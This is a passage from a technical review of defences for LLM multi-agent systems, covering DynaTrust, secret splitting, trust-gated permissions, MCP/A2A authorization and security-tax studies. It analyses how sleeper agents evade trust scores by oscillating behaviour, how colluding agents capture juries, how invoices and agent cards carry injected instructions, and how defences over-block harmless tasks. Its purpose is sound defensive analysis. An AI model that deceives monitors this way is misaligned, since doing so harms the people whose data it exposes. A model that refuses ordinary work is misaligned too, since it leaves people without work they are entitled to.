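The source of the 80.2 percent is less clear. Even if the fast check and the jury never caught the same attack, their separate rates would add up to only 47.5 percent. Isolation is the most likely source of the rest, because an agent the system has cut off can't carry out its later attacks. But Li and colleagues don't explain how the version without a changing score decides which agents to isolate, so the comparison can't fully separate the benefit of remembering an agent's behaviour from the benefit of removing the agent.

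The abstract has two small errors, neither of which changes the conclusion. It gives defence success rates "exceeding 86%", but DeepSeek-V3 on AutoGen reached 85.41 percent. It also reports a 41.7 percent improvement over AgentShield, a defence that judges each interaction without any history. The published averages are 92.4 and 48.7 percent, a difference of 43.7 percentage points, or about 90 percent in relative terms.

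The choice of attacks is a bigger concern. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote them, and a compressed version of the same model served as the Fast Auditor. The attacks were also derived from openly harmful requests, so a jury could probably recognise them more easily than a request for staff addresses "for tax verification".

### Blocking an instruction and removing an agent

In a separate run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the sleeper agent's score dropped sharply at several attacks, including those at turns 7 and 34, and partly recovered in between. It fell below 0.3 only at turn 69, when it reached 0.226. The system then replaced the agent with a copy, whose score was about 0.95 within three turns.

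Li and colleagues write that a single malicious action can make trust collapse, but in this run the collapse took much longer. They don't publish the size of the penalty, but the run gives a rough idea of it. One attack came at turn 89, so at most 19 came by turn 69. If all instructions had equal weight and the starting counts were small, a score of 0.226 requires a penalty of at least nine. A penalty much above 16 would have removed the agent at turn 7.

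DynaTrust screens instructions whatever the sender's trust score, so the jury can block an attack at turn 7 even if the agent stays in place for 69 turns. It makes sense to block more readily than to remove, because wrongly blocking an instruction loses one message, while wrongly removing an agent loses everything it remembers about the task. A version that isolated agents after a single failed check stopped slightly more attacks but completed far fewer tasks.

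The score can fall only when the screening detects an attack. An attack that gets past the auditor and the jury counts as good behaviour and raises the attacker's score.

The score does little to stop a patient attacker with a single goal. The compromised budgeting agent, for example, makes 49 ordinary requests before it asks for the home addresses. If the jury catches that request, the jury has protected the addresses, and a penalty of 10 then lowers the agent's score to 50/61, or 0.82. If the jury misses it, the attacker gets the addresses and the agent's score rises slightly.

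### Attackers who stay above the threshold

The published update rule in DynaTrust has no forgetting factor, so old good acts count as much as recent ones. With a penalty of 10, an agent can offset each violation with four or five good acts and keep its trust score above 0.3 indefinitely. An agent that has built up a good count of 500 would be removed only after its 117th detected violation.

Raising the penalty narrows this gap but makes honest agents more likely to lose trust. At a penalty of 100, an attacker could misbehave in only about 2.3 percent of its acts while staying above the threshold. But DynaTrust wrongly flags 2.4 percent of harmless tasks on average. If the same rate applied to single instructions, honest agents would eventually fall below the threshold too.

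One alternative is to judge only recent behaviour. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a system that gives each piece of an agent's work an anomaly score between 0 and 1 and permanently removes the agent when its average over the last five tasks reaches 0.65. In a simulation with 19 honest agents and three scripted attackers, the system removed no honest agents. After two rounds, it removed an attacker that corrupted all its work. One that corrupted 70 percent lasted 11 rounds, and one that corrupted 60 percent lasted 20.

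All three attackers were fairly reckless. If its honest work scored close to zero, an agent that never corrupted more than three of any five consecutive tasks would average about 0.6 at most, and the rule would never remove it. Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who know the threshold and plan around it.

Changing the settings replaces one problem with another. In further simulations, lengthening the window from three tasks to 20 increased the average delay before detection from 6.1 rounds to 48. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 cut the delay to 7.3 rounds, but the system then wrongly removed 13.2 percent of the honest agents. With thresholds of 0.55 or more, it removed no honest agents, but detection took up to 15.7 rounds.

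Researchers knew about this tactic before language models existed. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls it strategic oscillation and lists it with fake transactions and dishonest feedback among the weaknesses that an older system, TrustGuard, tried to fix.

An attacker would find it harder to plan around a score that it can't see. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the system's owner sets trust weights using questions with known answers, and agents can't see the weights assigned to them. But each agent sees a weight next to every message it receives, so two colluding agents could tell each other their weights.

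One variant in the same work fixes the weights after a warm-up period, so a sleeper agent only has to behave until then. Another variant starts with ten warm-up questions and then updates the weights on a random fifth of the later ones, so an agent that can't tell which questions count can't limit its good behaviour to those.

As a further remedy, Jøsang and Ismail had already suggested giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that nobody can build a strong reputation from trivial ones. DynaTrust applies this idea only in part, since it gives critical tasks extra weight but counts even the least important task as at least one full good act. Under a stricter version, 49 requests for a payroll total would add almost nothing to the case for releasing home addresses.

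### Jurors who support each other

DynaTrust also assumes that most jurors are honest. Li and colleagues concede that a group of malicious agents could dominate the jury for a subject and approve each other's instructions, much as the eBay sellers praised each other. Such a group could also vote against an honest agent until the system removed it.

Because jurors report their own confidence, an attacker may not need a majority. Suppose two honest jurors each have a trust score of 0.9 but are only half sure that an instruction is harmful. Their votes weigh 0.45 each, or 0.90 together. A sleeper agent with a score of 0.95 that claims complete certainty outvotes them both, because its vote weighs 0.95. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns about this problem in systems that choose agents by self-reported confidence, which can't tell real certainty from invented certainty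 without an independent check.

EigenTrust, an older reputation method for file-sharing networks, offers a partial solution. To stop malicious groups from raising their own scores, it relies on peers that the designer trusts from the start. A developer could likewise reserve some seats on the jury for models that take no part in the work and read none of its documents. It would help if these were different models from those the rest of the team uses, because agents running on the same model may all miss the same attack.

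Larger juries also take longer. Every instruction that the fast check doesn't clear needs several more model calls before an agent can act on it. Li and colleagues list the extra delay and computation as a limitation for large systems that must respond quickly, but give no timings.

### Clean copies and cut links

Replacing an agent only helps if the copy doesn't inherit the fault. DynaTrust's copy starts without the old memory, which removes any malicious instruction stored there. But it has the same role and, presumably, the same underlying model. If someone trained the model to misbehave at a trigger, or tampered with the description of its role, the copy will misbehave too. The copy may also reread the supplier's invoice that misled the original. In the 100-turn run, the replacement held up against the attack at turn 89, but the researchers had made particular agents malicious, so this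 is weak evidence about faults in the underlying model.

A flawed copy also gets a clean trust score. The attacker benefits as an eBay seller does by changing his name, except that here the defence itself provides the new identity. Sporas, an older reputation system, started newcomers at the minimum score so that no one would gain by changing identity. DynaTrust can't do the same, because it would isolate any agent that started below 0.3. *SGTO-MAS* (2026) corrects an agent's trust score for the number of interactions behind it, so that a new agent doesn't get high trust on little evidence. A developer could also let the copy do routine work but keep it off juries until it has a record, and call in a person if a second copy fails in the same way.

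Cutting the original agent's links stops new messages, but its neighbours may still have the old ones in their memories and act on them later.

Other defences look for suspicious patterns across the whole network. G-Safeguard, a baseline in *SAIGuard* (2026), represents the agents' messages as a graph, trains a neural network to find harmful agents, and isolates them. This could reveal a group whose members look harmless individually. However, *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) warns that defences that compare numerical representations of messages can fail. They need malicious and harmless messages to have clearly different representations, which is less likely when an attacker writes like an ordinary colleague.

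Before any agent misbehaves, a developer can also restrict which agents can communicate with one another. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) cites research showing that a network's structure affects how harm spreads through it. Li and colleagues cite a finding that harmful content spreads faster when every agent can communicate with every other. If the budgeting agent can reach only the payroll agent, a sleeper in its place can't recruit the auditing agent or flatter a future juror, even if its trust score is high.

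## Making disclosure and permissions depend on trust

An agent with an excellent record can still receive more information than it needs or hold permissions it shouldn't have. Some researchers therefore limit disclosure and permissions directly. Xu and colleagues found that custodians revealed more when their prompts expressed more trust, and tried two ways to restrict what a custodian can reveal. Nipu and colleagues calculate a trust score from several kinds of check and let an agent keep a permission only while its score is high enough.

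### Splitting a secret and checking each disclosure

The first defence divides a secret among *n* custodians. A seeker needs the parts held by *k* of them to reconstruct it. The custodians also release information in stages and check it against one another.

A straight line is enough to show how such a scheme can work. Suppose the warehouse code is 107 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The developer picks a line that starts at 107, such as 107 + 40*x*, and gives the custodians its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 147, 187 and 227. Two of these points determine the line and therefore the code. One point lies on countless lines with different starting values, so it reveals very little. (Real schemes use a form of arithmetic in which it reveals nothing.)

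This works for numbers, but many of the secrets in the experiment were statements, e.g. that a company is nearly bankrupt. Xu and colleagues describe their scheme only as *k*-of-*n* and don't explain how they divided these statements.

Splitting also protects a secret only if the custodians are fairly careful to begin with. If each of three custodians gives up its part with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do so is

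3*q*² − 2*q*³.

For *q* = 0.05, this is less than 0.01. But for *q* = 0.71, Llama-3-8B's exposure rate at high trust, it is about 0.80, so splitting would make a leak more likely. Requiring all three parts would lower the chance to 0.36. Custodians that run on the same model and read similar prompts will probably make the same mistakes, though, so the real benefit would be smaller.

The second defence is a guardian agent that checks what the custodian is about to send. It compares the message first with the privacy policy and then with the minimum necessary information. It can let the message through, shorten it, refuse it or ask for verification. The defence also includes coaching for the custodian, such as extra policy text, stock phrases for refusing requests, and practice against simulated attacks. Xu and colleagues tested these measures as one package, so a developer can't tell whether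 the checks or the coaching contributed more.

They tested each defence separately on AgentScope with two models. The table gives the over-exposure rate (OER) at each trust level and the authorization drift (AD).

| Model and defence | OER at τ = 0.1 | OER at τ = 0.5 | OER at τ = 0.9 | AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, none | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek, splitting | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.006 |
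| DeepSeek, guardian | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3-8B, splitting | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.009 |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.013 |

At high trust, both defences cut Llama-3-8B's exposure by about half and DeepSeek's by about a fifth. If each average again covers about 80 runs, the improvement for Llama-3-8B is much too large to be due to chance, but the improvement for DeepSeek could be due to chance. Even with a defence, exposure at high trust stayed between 0.36 and 0.40. Telling the custodian not to trust the seeker kept exposure much lower.

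At low trust, splitting increased exposure for both models. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra turns the custodians need to coordinate and exchange metadata (information about the parts rather than the secret itself). These exchanges contain no personal information, but the strict measure counts them as slight exposure. If that is right, the same overhead probably inflates the scores at high trust too, which would mean splitting works better there than the table suggests.

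The explanation is hard to reconcile with their definition of the OER, which covers only sensitive items in the final output. Another possibility is that more custodians create more chances for a leak. If revealing any one part counts as exposure, three custodians that each leak at a rate of 0.05 would produce an overall rate of about 0.14, close to the 0.15 measured for Llama-3-8B. But by the same reasoning, the rate should be near 1 at high trust, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

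The rise in exposure at low trust also makes splitting look better on AD, which falls when the three rates move closer together, even if the lowest one rose. Had DeepSeek's exposure at low trust stayed at 0.12, its AD with splitting would have been about 0.013 instead of 0.006. Xu and colleagues recommend splitting as the main defence, with a guardian for supervision, partly because splitting gave the lowest AD. But the guardian left less exposure for both models when averaged over the three trust levels. Xu and colleagues did not test the two defences together.

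In the payroll example, the developer could split the records among three payroll agents, each with the records for a third of the staff. Each agent would return one subtotal, and the budgeting agent would add them up. No single agent could leak the full salary list. The subtotals would reveal slightly more than a single total does, especially if one of the groups was small.

### Five layers of trust and a test for each permission

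Both defences leave the custodian's trust in the seeker unchanged. Nipu and colleagues propose a method, Trust-Gated Capability Control, that calculates trust while the system runs and uses it to decide what an agent may do. A "capability" here is permission to do something, such as call a tool, change a record or send a certain kind of message.

The method keeps five trust scores for each agent, in a fixed order:

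1. epistemic reliability, i.e. whether its claims are correct and its confidence is justified
2. behavioural alignment, i.e. whether it cooperates
3. role awareness, i.e. whether it keeps to its job
4. social accountability
5. institutional governance

Every layer needs its own regular check. Nipu and colleagues suggest checks such as calibration tests, role-conformance tests and audit trails. For the budgeting agent, a developer might test the first layer by comparing the agent's figures with bank statements, and the third by looking for requests that a budget doesn't require.

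Each layer's score is a Beta score with a penalty for failures and gradual forgetting, much like the reputation scores for sleeper agents. Suppose an agent passes a share ρ of the checks on one layer, and each failure counts ω times as much as a success. On average, each step then adds ρ to the good count and ω(1 − ρ) to the bad count. Forgetting shrinks both counts at the same rate, so it affects how quickly the score moves but not where it settles. The long-run score has the same form as for an honest agent's accidents, with ω in place of a penalty of 10:

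T* = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

With ω = 3, the score of an agent that passes 90 percent of its checks settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. The score of an agent that passes 30 percent settles at 0.3/(0.3 + 2.1) = 0.125. The penalty makes both scores lower than the pass rates, which is why Nipu and colleagues call the formula conservative.

The scores then affect one another. A weak lower layer reduces the usable trust in the layers above it, because an agent's cooperative manner is worth little if its claims are wrong. For layer *l*, the effective trust is

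Eₗ = Tₗ × ∏ (1 − Cₗₖ(1 − Tₖ)),

where the product contains one factor for every lower layer *k*. The number Cₗₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly layer *l* depends on layer *k*. At 0, a failure in the lower layer has no effect. At 1, the upper layer's trust is simply multiplied by the lower layer's, so a score of 0 in the lower layer reduces both to 0.

Next, the method combines the five effective scores into one number, the composite trust:

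Φ = (α₁E₁ᵖ + … + α₅E₅ᵖ)^(1/p).

The α's are weights that add up to 1. Nipu and colleagues use a negative *p*, which pulls the result towards the lowest score, whereas *p* = 1 would give an ordinary weighted average. Suppose four of five equally weighted layers have an effective trust of 0.75 and the fifth has 0.125. The ordinary average is 0.625, which largely hides the low score. With *p* = −6, the composite is only 0.16.

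The system updates the weights over time by estimating how much harm each layer has recently caused and giving more weight to the layers that caused the most. Nipu and colleagues prove that in the long run this does nearly as well as the best fixed set of weights chosen with hindsight. The guarantee depends on someone attributing each failure to the correct layer. It covers how well the weights track the failures, not how much harm the system prevents.

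An agent holds a permission only if its composite trust score meets the threshold for that permission, along with any thresholds set for particular layers. The developer could set a low threshold for reading the payroll total and a higher one for changing a bonus date, and require high trust in the role layer for both. The system repeats the test at every step and revokes the permission as soon as the agent fails it. If trust in any layer falls very low, the system can also try to repair the fault, for example by making the agent check its claims against an external source.

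### What the proof establishes

Nipu and colleagues claim that this method provably breaks the trust paradox. They compare it with a simpler system that grants permissions on the behavioural score alone. In that system, an agent can become completely unreliable and keep every permission as long as it stays agreeable. Under their rule, the agent loses each permission whose threshold is above κδ, where δ is its trust in the failing layer and κ is a number that depends on the weights and on *p*.

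With five equal weights and *p* = −6, κ is about 1.31, so a permission with a threshold of 0.55 must be lost once trust in the first layer falls below 0.42, however well the agent behaves otherwise. The proof is sound and follows from how a power mean treats low values. The guarantee weakens if the changing weights become very uneven. If the smallest weight drops to 0.01, κ rises to about 2.15, and first-layer trust has to fall below roughly 0.26 before the guarantee applies.

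The argument assumes that every layer has an informative check, that the developer knows which layers depend on which, and that the thresholds are suitable. The first assumption matters most, because the method can react to a failing layer only after a check detects the failure. Such checks are hard to build for language models. For instance, many of the difficulties with weighting agents' answers arose because judges could not reliably recognise a wrong answer.

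Nipu and colleagues also assume an attacker that suits their defense, a sleeper agent that stays polite while its claims turn into confident falsehoods. The compromised budgeting agent doesn't need to lie to get the home addresses. Until it asks for them, it passes the checks on every layer, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The proof also concerns a different problem from the original paradox. Xu and colleagues measured what a trusting custodian writes in its replies, in an experiment where the agents had no tools, whereas Nipu and colleagues' proof is about which permissions a distrusted agent keeps. An honest and reliable budgeting agent passes the test, and an overly helpful payroll agent can still send it the entire salary list. The method lets a developer treat each kind of message as a permission, but the developer would then need something that recognises a salary list before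 it goes out, which is the guardian agent's job.

The proof also does not cover task success, the other half of the paradox. Almost any rule for revoking permissions reduces exposure, including one that revokes them all. A method must reduce exposure while agents still complete their work to break the paradox.

### Why revocation took only three steps

The method was tested in a numerical simulation of a single agent, without a language model. At each step, a random draw decided whether the agent passed its check on each layer. It passed about 90 percent of the checks for the first 80 steps. After that, its pass rate fell to 30 percent on the first layer and was 93 percent on the behavioural layer. The settings were ω = 3, *p* = −6, a forgetting factor of 0.985 and a permission threshold of 0.55. Over 400 runs, the agent lost its permission a mean of 3.1 steps and a median of two steps after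 the change.

Nipu and colleagues also report that 20,000 random sets of scores never violated their bounds on the composite, and that the simulated scores matched the long-run formula to within 0.007 on average. These results show that they did the algebra and programming correctly, but provide no evidence about agents, because the simulation generated its data from the same assumptions as the formulas. The results list also includes "Breaks TVP" with the observed outcome "yes", although the simulation measured neither exposure nor task success.

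The three steps look impressive until one calculates how much trust an honest agent has to spare. The other layers depended on the first one in the simulation, but Nipu and colleagues don't state how strongly. Suppose the dependence is full, the weights are equal and the upper layers don't affect each other. An honest agent with 0.75 on every layer has an effective trust of 0.75 on the first and 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 on the other four. Its composite is

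(0.2 × 0.75⁻⁶ + 0.8 × 0.5625⁻⁶)^(−1/6) ≈ 0.58.

This is only 0.03 above the threshold. After a long period of good service, one failed check on the first layer lowers the composite to about 0.56, and a second consecutive failure lowers it to 0.54. An agent that fails 70 percent of its checks takes 2.9 steps on average to fail twice, close to the 3.1 steps in the simulation.

So the speed probably comes from the small margin, because the score itself moves slowly. With a forgetting factor of 0.985, first-layer trust takes 20 to 30 steps to reach 0.42, the level at which the proof guarantees revocation, and more than 100 steps to approach its new level of 0.125.

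An honest agent also fails a tenth of its checks, and sometimes two or three of those failures come close together. On the same assumptions, its composite would be below 0.55 in roughly a quarter to a third of all steps, so it would keep losing the permission and getting it back. Nipu and colleagues say one of their goals is to preserve honest agents' permissions, but they don't report how often an honest agent lost one. They could have found out by counting revocations in the 80 steps before the agent turned bad.

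The margin is narrow mainly because of the dependence between layers. Without it, the honest agent's composite would be 0.75, and ordinary bad luck would almost never push it below 0.55, but the compromised agent would keep its permission for about 20 to 30 steps instead of three. The guarantee can be proved without the dependence, since one low score is enough to pull down the power mean. A developer could therefore leave the dependence out and accept slower revocation, or lower the threshold for permissions whose loss would be more disruptive than their misuse.

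The better choice depends on what an agent can do in 20 steps. The delay hardly matters if the agent can only read the same payroll total 20 times, but if it can send one home address per step, 20 people are affected, and even a three-step delay is too long.

### Tokens and scopes in MCP

To grant and withdraw permissions, Nipu and colleagues propose using two existing standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Both let a program present a credential that allows certain actions, but neither determines which permissions each agent should have. Trust-Gated Capability Control is meant to decide that.

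Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The fifth release of the specification, dated July 28, 2026, tightened the rules on authorization.

Those rules build on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to someone's data. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes three parties. In the payroll example, an MCP server stands in front of the payroll database, the budgeting agent's software is the client, and the company's login system is the authorization server. The exchange works as follows:

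1. The client sends a request without a credential. The server rejects it, indicates where to find the authorization server, and should list the scopes the client needs. A scope is a named permission, such as reading files.
2. The client asks the authorization server for those scopes and identifies the MCP server it wants to use.
3. The user approves, and the authorization server issues an access token, a string of characters that represents the permission.
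4. The client includes the token in every request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

If the agent later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scopes. The client can then request a token with more permissions.

Some of these rules put firm limits on trust. An MCP server must reject a token that the authorization server issued for a different MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids an MCP server from passing a client's token on to another service. If the payroll server needs information from a bank, it has to get its own token for the bank. An attacker who takes over one server therefore can't use the tokens that server receives to access every other service as the budgeting agent.

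Authorization is optional in MCP. Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens, but the specification doesn't require it or set a maximum lifetime. A client may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. This is useful for an agent that works overnight, but it means the agent's access doesn't necessarily end when an access token expires.

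Even if a system revokes permissions in three steps, long-lived tokens can still delay the effect. Suppose the budgeting agent makes a request every ten seconds and its token lasts an hour. If the payroll server checks only whether the token is valid, the agent could make up to 360 requests after losing the system's trust. To benefit from fast revocation, the developer has to make the server check the current trust decision for every request or use tokens that last only seconds.

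Permissions in MCP also tend to accumulate. When a client needs an extra scope, the specification recommends that it request its earlier scopes again too, to avoid losing access it may still need. A budgeting agent that once had a good reason to change a record would keep that permission for the rest of its work unless the developer removed it. Least privilege would require permissions to shrink as each part of the task ends.

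In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) describes the latest changes as clarifications of established practice. For example, if a response identifies the authorization server that sent it, the client must now check this so that it doesn't accept one server's response as another's. The client must also keep credentials from different authorization servers separate. These rules help programs identify each other, but they don't measure whether an agent's behaviour has changed.

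The preferred way for an MCP client to identify itself is now with a web address. The authorization server reads a description of the client at that address, so whoever controls the domain vouches for the client. The server can choose to accept only domains it trusts. An older method, in which unknown clients register themselves, is deprecated but still permitted. The address identifies the software, but it doesn't show whether the agent has just read a supplier's invoice with hidden instructions. *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026), by MCP's lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky, lists agent identity and security for companies among the priorities for future releases.

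A trust score can't protect a payroll database if its server doesn't authenticate callers, and many servers may not follow even the existing rules. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may have fallen behind. The only figures on this are second-hand. Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28*, a press text about a company that develops an MCP product, reports on a May 2026 preprint from Fudan University. The researchers found 7,973 reachable servers, of which 40.55 percent offered their tools without any authentication. They also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers they examined that used OAuth.

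### Requests for authorization between agents in A2A

MCP fits a permission test fairly well because a request names the tool the agent is trying to call. The software can look up that tool and compare the agent's trust level with the tool's threshold. Requests between agents in A2A are less precise.

An agent that uses A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its address, its skills and the credentials it accepts. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends that agents grant only the permissions a client needs, and describes how an agent can require different scopes for different skills. The payroll agent could offer team totals under one scope and corrections to records under another. Red Hat (2025) explains that a client obtains its credentials outside A2A and sends them in the header of the web request, separate from the text that the agents write to each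 other. Claiming in a message that the finance director has approved a request therefore doesn't give an agent the director's credential.

Owners can also sign their Agent Cards. In *A2A v1.0* (2026), Ghumare describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that other agents send their work to the attacker. Checking the signature would expose the change, but a correctly signed card can still come from an untrustworthy owner or contain text meant to manipulate the model that reads it. Ghumare therefore advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input.

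The main gap is in the requests. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity software for agents, points out that A2A has no standard field for the skill or action a client is requesting, so the receiving agent has to work it out from free text. The payroll agent's card may list separate scopes for totals and corrections, but the message "sort out the March bonuses" doesn't specify either. A model has to interpret the message before software can apply the right threshold, so the permission test again depends on the model's judgment.

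AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client declares the action it is requesting. The declaration should only narrow what the client may do, since otherwise an attacker could gain a permission by declaring it. The payroll agent would also have to check that the work it is about to do matches the declaration. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

AGNTCY's own software controls permissions for each tool. An administrator lists the tools that an agent may call and marks each one as allowed, denied or requiring a person's approval. The software checks this list at every call, so a change takes effect on the next call even if the agent's token is still valid. Trust-Gated Capability Control needs this kind of immediate revocation. But the permission covers everything the agent does, not just one task. If the budgeting agent is allowed to read salaries for an audit, it can also read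 them later for a budget, unless the administrator changes the list.

A2A has a standard way for an agent to pause a task and explain what authorization it needs. The payroll agent can use it when it receives a request for home addresses that it has no authority to fulfil. The budgeting agent can then pause its own task and pass the question to whoever assigned that task. Eventually the question reaches a person, who can see that a budget doesn't require addresses. Ghumare advises against sending any resulting credential back through the same chain of messages, because every agent along the way could read it.

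The person's decision depends on an explanation written by an agent, and an agent that has accepted the invoice's story about "tax verification" may repeat it. AGNTCY recommends showing the approver both the original objective and the specific action, which would help. Software can enforce a limit on the action, but a database can't test a request against the objective, which is written in ordinary prose.

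A2A leaves it to the developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension to define what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how someone can revoke it. The working draft of the specification adds that an agent must not assume a credential covers later messages in the same task unless one of those three provides for it. If a manager approves one look at the March bonuses, the developer still has to decide whether the payroll agent may answer a follow-up question about them or must ask the manager again.

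## What limits on trust cost in completed work

A payroll agent that never replied to anyone would block every attack, so a developer who counted only blocked attacks could choose a useless system.

### What a fair test measures

A fair test runs the same tasks under four conditions, with and without the limit and with and without an attacker. When there is no attacker, any drop in task success with the limit in place shows how much it reduces completed work in normal use. When there is an attacker, researchers have to record both whether the attack succeeds and whether the agents still do their legitimate work. Both comparisons need the results without the limit, because some attacks fail even without it and agents fail some tasks even when nobody interferes.

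*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why task success under attack needs its own measurement. An attacker tried to make an agent call a malicious tool instead of researching and summarising a topic. Three defences prevented the call, so they all get the same score for stopping the attack, but none let the agent finish its task. The first blocked the whole request, so the agent did no work. With the second, the agent never returned to its original task. With the third, it did the research but not the summary. *SafeHarness* (2026) avoids this problem by counting an attacked task as a success only if the agent both completes it and stays safe.

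The test should also record false positives, delay and computing cost. A false positive can ruin a task, or only delay it if the agent finds another way to do it. Having a second model read every message costs money even if that model never makes a mistake. Some drawbacks appear only over several tasks. Chu and Huang point out that taking over a partner's work hides the strengths that delegating it would reveal. A budgeting agent that always adds up the salaries itself will never learn whether it could have relied on the payroll agent.

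*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, recommends reporting safety, compliance with rules and preserved usefulness together, but few studies measure all three.

A security score can be misleading by itself. AgentDoG, an existing defence, is a model that reviews the record of an agent's steps and can block the next one. When Kachuee and colleagues tested it with agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra, it cut the success rate of attacks from 27.1 to 13.0 percent, but it also cut success on harmless tasks from 50.0 to 25.5 percent. In one case it blocked a web search for the name of the Zodiac killer, so the agent gave no answer.

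More than half of the attacks in that average came from two benchmarks with only one agent. Across the four multi-agent benchmarks, weighted by number of cases, AgentDoG halved task success, from about 42 to 21 percent, but lowered attack success only from about 14.0 to 12.8 percent.

Careless measurement of task success can also mislead. A newer version of AgentDoG blocked an internal message containing the result of a database query. The notification agent still sent its email, but the email said the data were unavailable. A test that checked only whether the email was sent would have counted this as a success.

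### The security tax in a simulated laboratory

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to measure how much protection reduces cooperation between agents. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Atlas managed the project, and Deng wrote the code that controlled the laboratory's robot. Soon after the agents started work, the researchers sent one of the other five, chosen at random, a malicious instruction meant to make the robot cause an explosion. Agents that believed the instruction often passed it on in their own words.

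The researchers tried four defences, which mainly limited the requests agents would obey. Two were safety instructions in the system prompt. The passive version warned agents about suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to stop such messages from spreading. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, were false memories of receiving an unrelated malicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to a certain address. In the passive vaccine the agent had refused the request, and in the active vaccine it had also warned its colleagues.

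The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence, and measured robustness as the share that ended without an explosion. They measured cooperation separately by giving six harmless but unusual instructions to 30 agents that had already exchanged seven messages in normal work. GPT-4o judged whether the agents complied.

| Defence | Robustness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
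| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

These are averages over five OpenAI models from 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o. The safety instructions reduced cooperation by far the most, by 26 to 35 percentage points. For the later version of GPT-4o, active instructions raised robustness from 80.6 to 100 percent, but cooperation fell from 91.7 to 16.7 percent. A passive vaccine also raised that model's robustness to 100 percent, and its cooperation stayed at 91.7 percent.

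Active vaccines gave the best average robustness with no measurable loss of completed work, which is some evidence against the trust paradox. Perhaps an example helps a model recognise a malicious request, while a general warning makes it treat anything unusual as suspicious. The vaccines didn't work for every model. With GPT-4o mini, half of the simulations ended in an explosion both without a defence and with a passive vaccine. The average gain from passive vaccines is also small enough to be due to chance.

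Neither score measures completed work. A simulation also ended when the agents stopped exchanging messages or reached the message limit, and it then counted as robust even if the laboratory had done no research. A defence that stopped the team from working at all would therefore have scored 100 percent for robustness. The cooperation score measures only willingness to follow odd instructions, and Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that this may not match how well agents work together. An agent that first asked for a reason might work better with others than one that complied at once.

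The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and the attacks and defences were simple.

### Isolating an agent after one failed check

Li and colleagues came closer to measuring completed work when they tested DynaTrust, which lowers an agent's trust score after bad behaviour. They counted a harmless programming task as complete only if the code passed all its tests. They also compared DynaTrust with a much harsher rule that isolates an agent after one failed check.

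| Rule | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The 0 percent is true by definition, since the first column leaves out attacks that the models refused on their own, which were about 7 percent of the total. All the tests mixed attacks with harmless tasks, so there is no result for a system that is not under attack.

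Li and colleagues call immediate isolation "zero-trust", but it is harsher than the security principle of that name, which doesn't require software to cut off a sender permanently after refusing one request. A payroll agent following the principle would refuse the budgeting agent's request for home addresses but still consider its next request for a total as usual. DynaTrust, which checks even trusted agents, is closer to the principle than immediate isolation is.

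Immediate isolation lowered task success by 18.9 percentage points, more than its false positive rate alone would explain. If every wrongly flagged task had failed and nothing else had changed, task success would have fallen by about 13 points (15.3 percent of 85.4). The rest of the loss probably came from later tasks that needed an agent the system had already removed. With DynaTrust, task success fell by only half a point although the system flagged 2.2 percent of harmless tasks, so the teams may have completed some of those tasks anyway.

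### When the stricter rule pays

Immediate isolation blocked slightly more attacks than DynaTrust, so it could still be the better choice if a successful attack is expensive enough. Let *N* be the number of harmless tasks for every attack, *V* the value of one completed task, and *L* the loss from one successful attack. Compared with DynaTrust, immediate isolation blocks an extra 0.948 − 0.924 = 0.024 of the attacks, but completes 0.849 − 0.665 = 0.184 fewer of the harmless tasks. It is better only if

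0.024 × *L* > *N* × 0.184 × *V*.

The tests had five harmless tasks for every attack, so *N* = 5. The loss from a successful attack, *L*, would then have to be more than 5 × 0.184 / 0.024, or about 38, times the value of a completed task, *V*.

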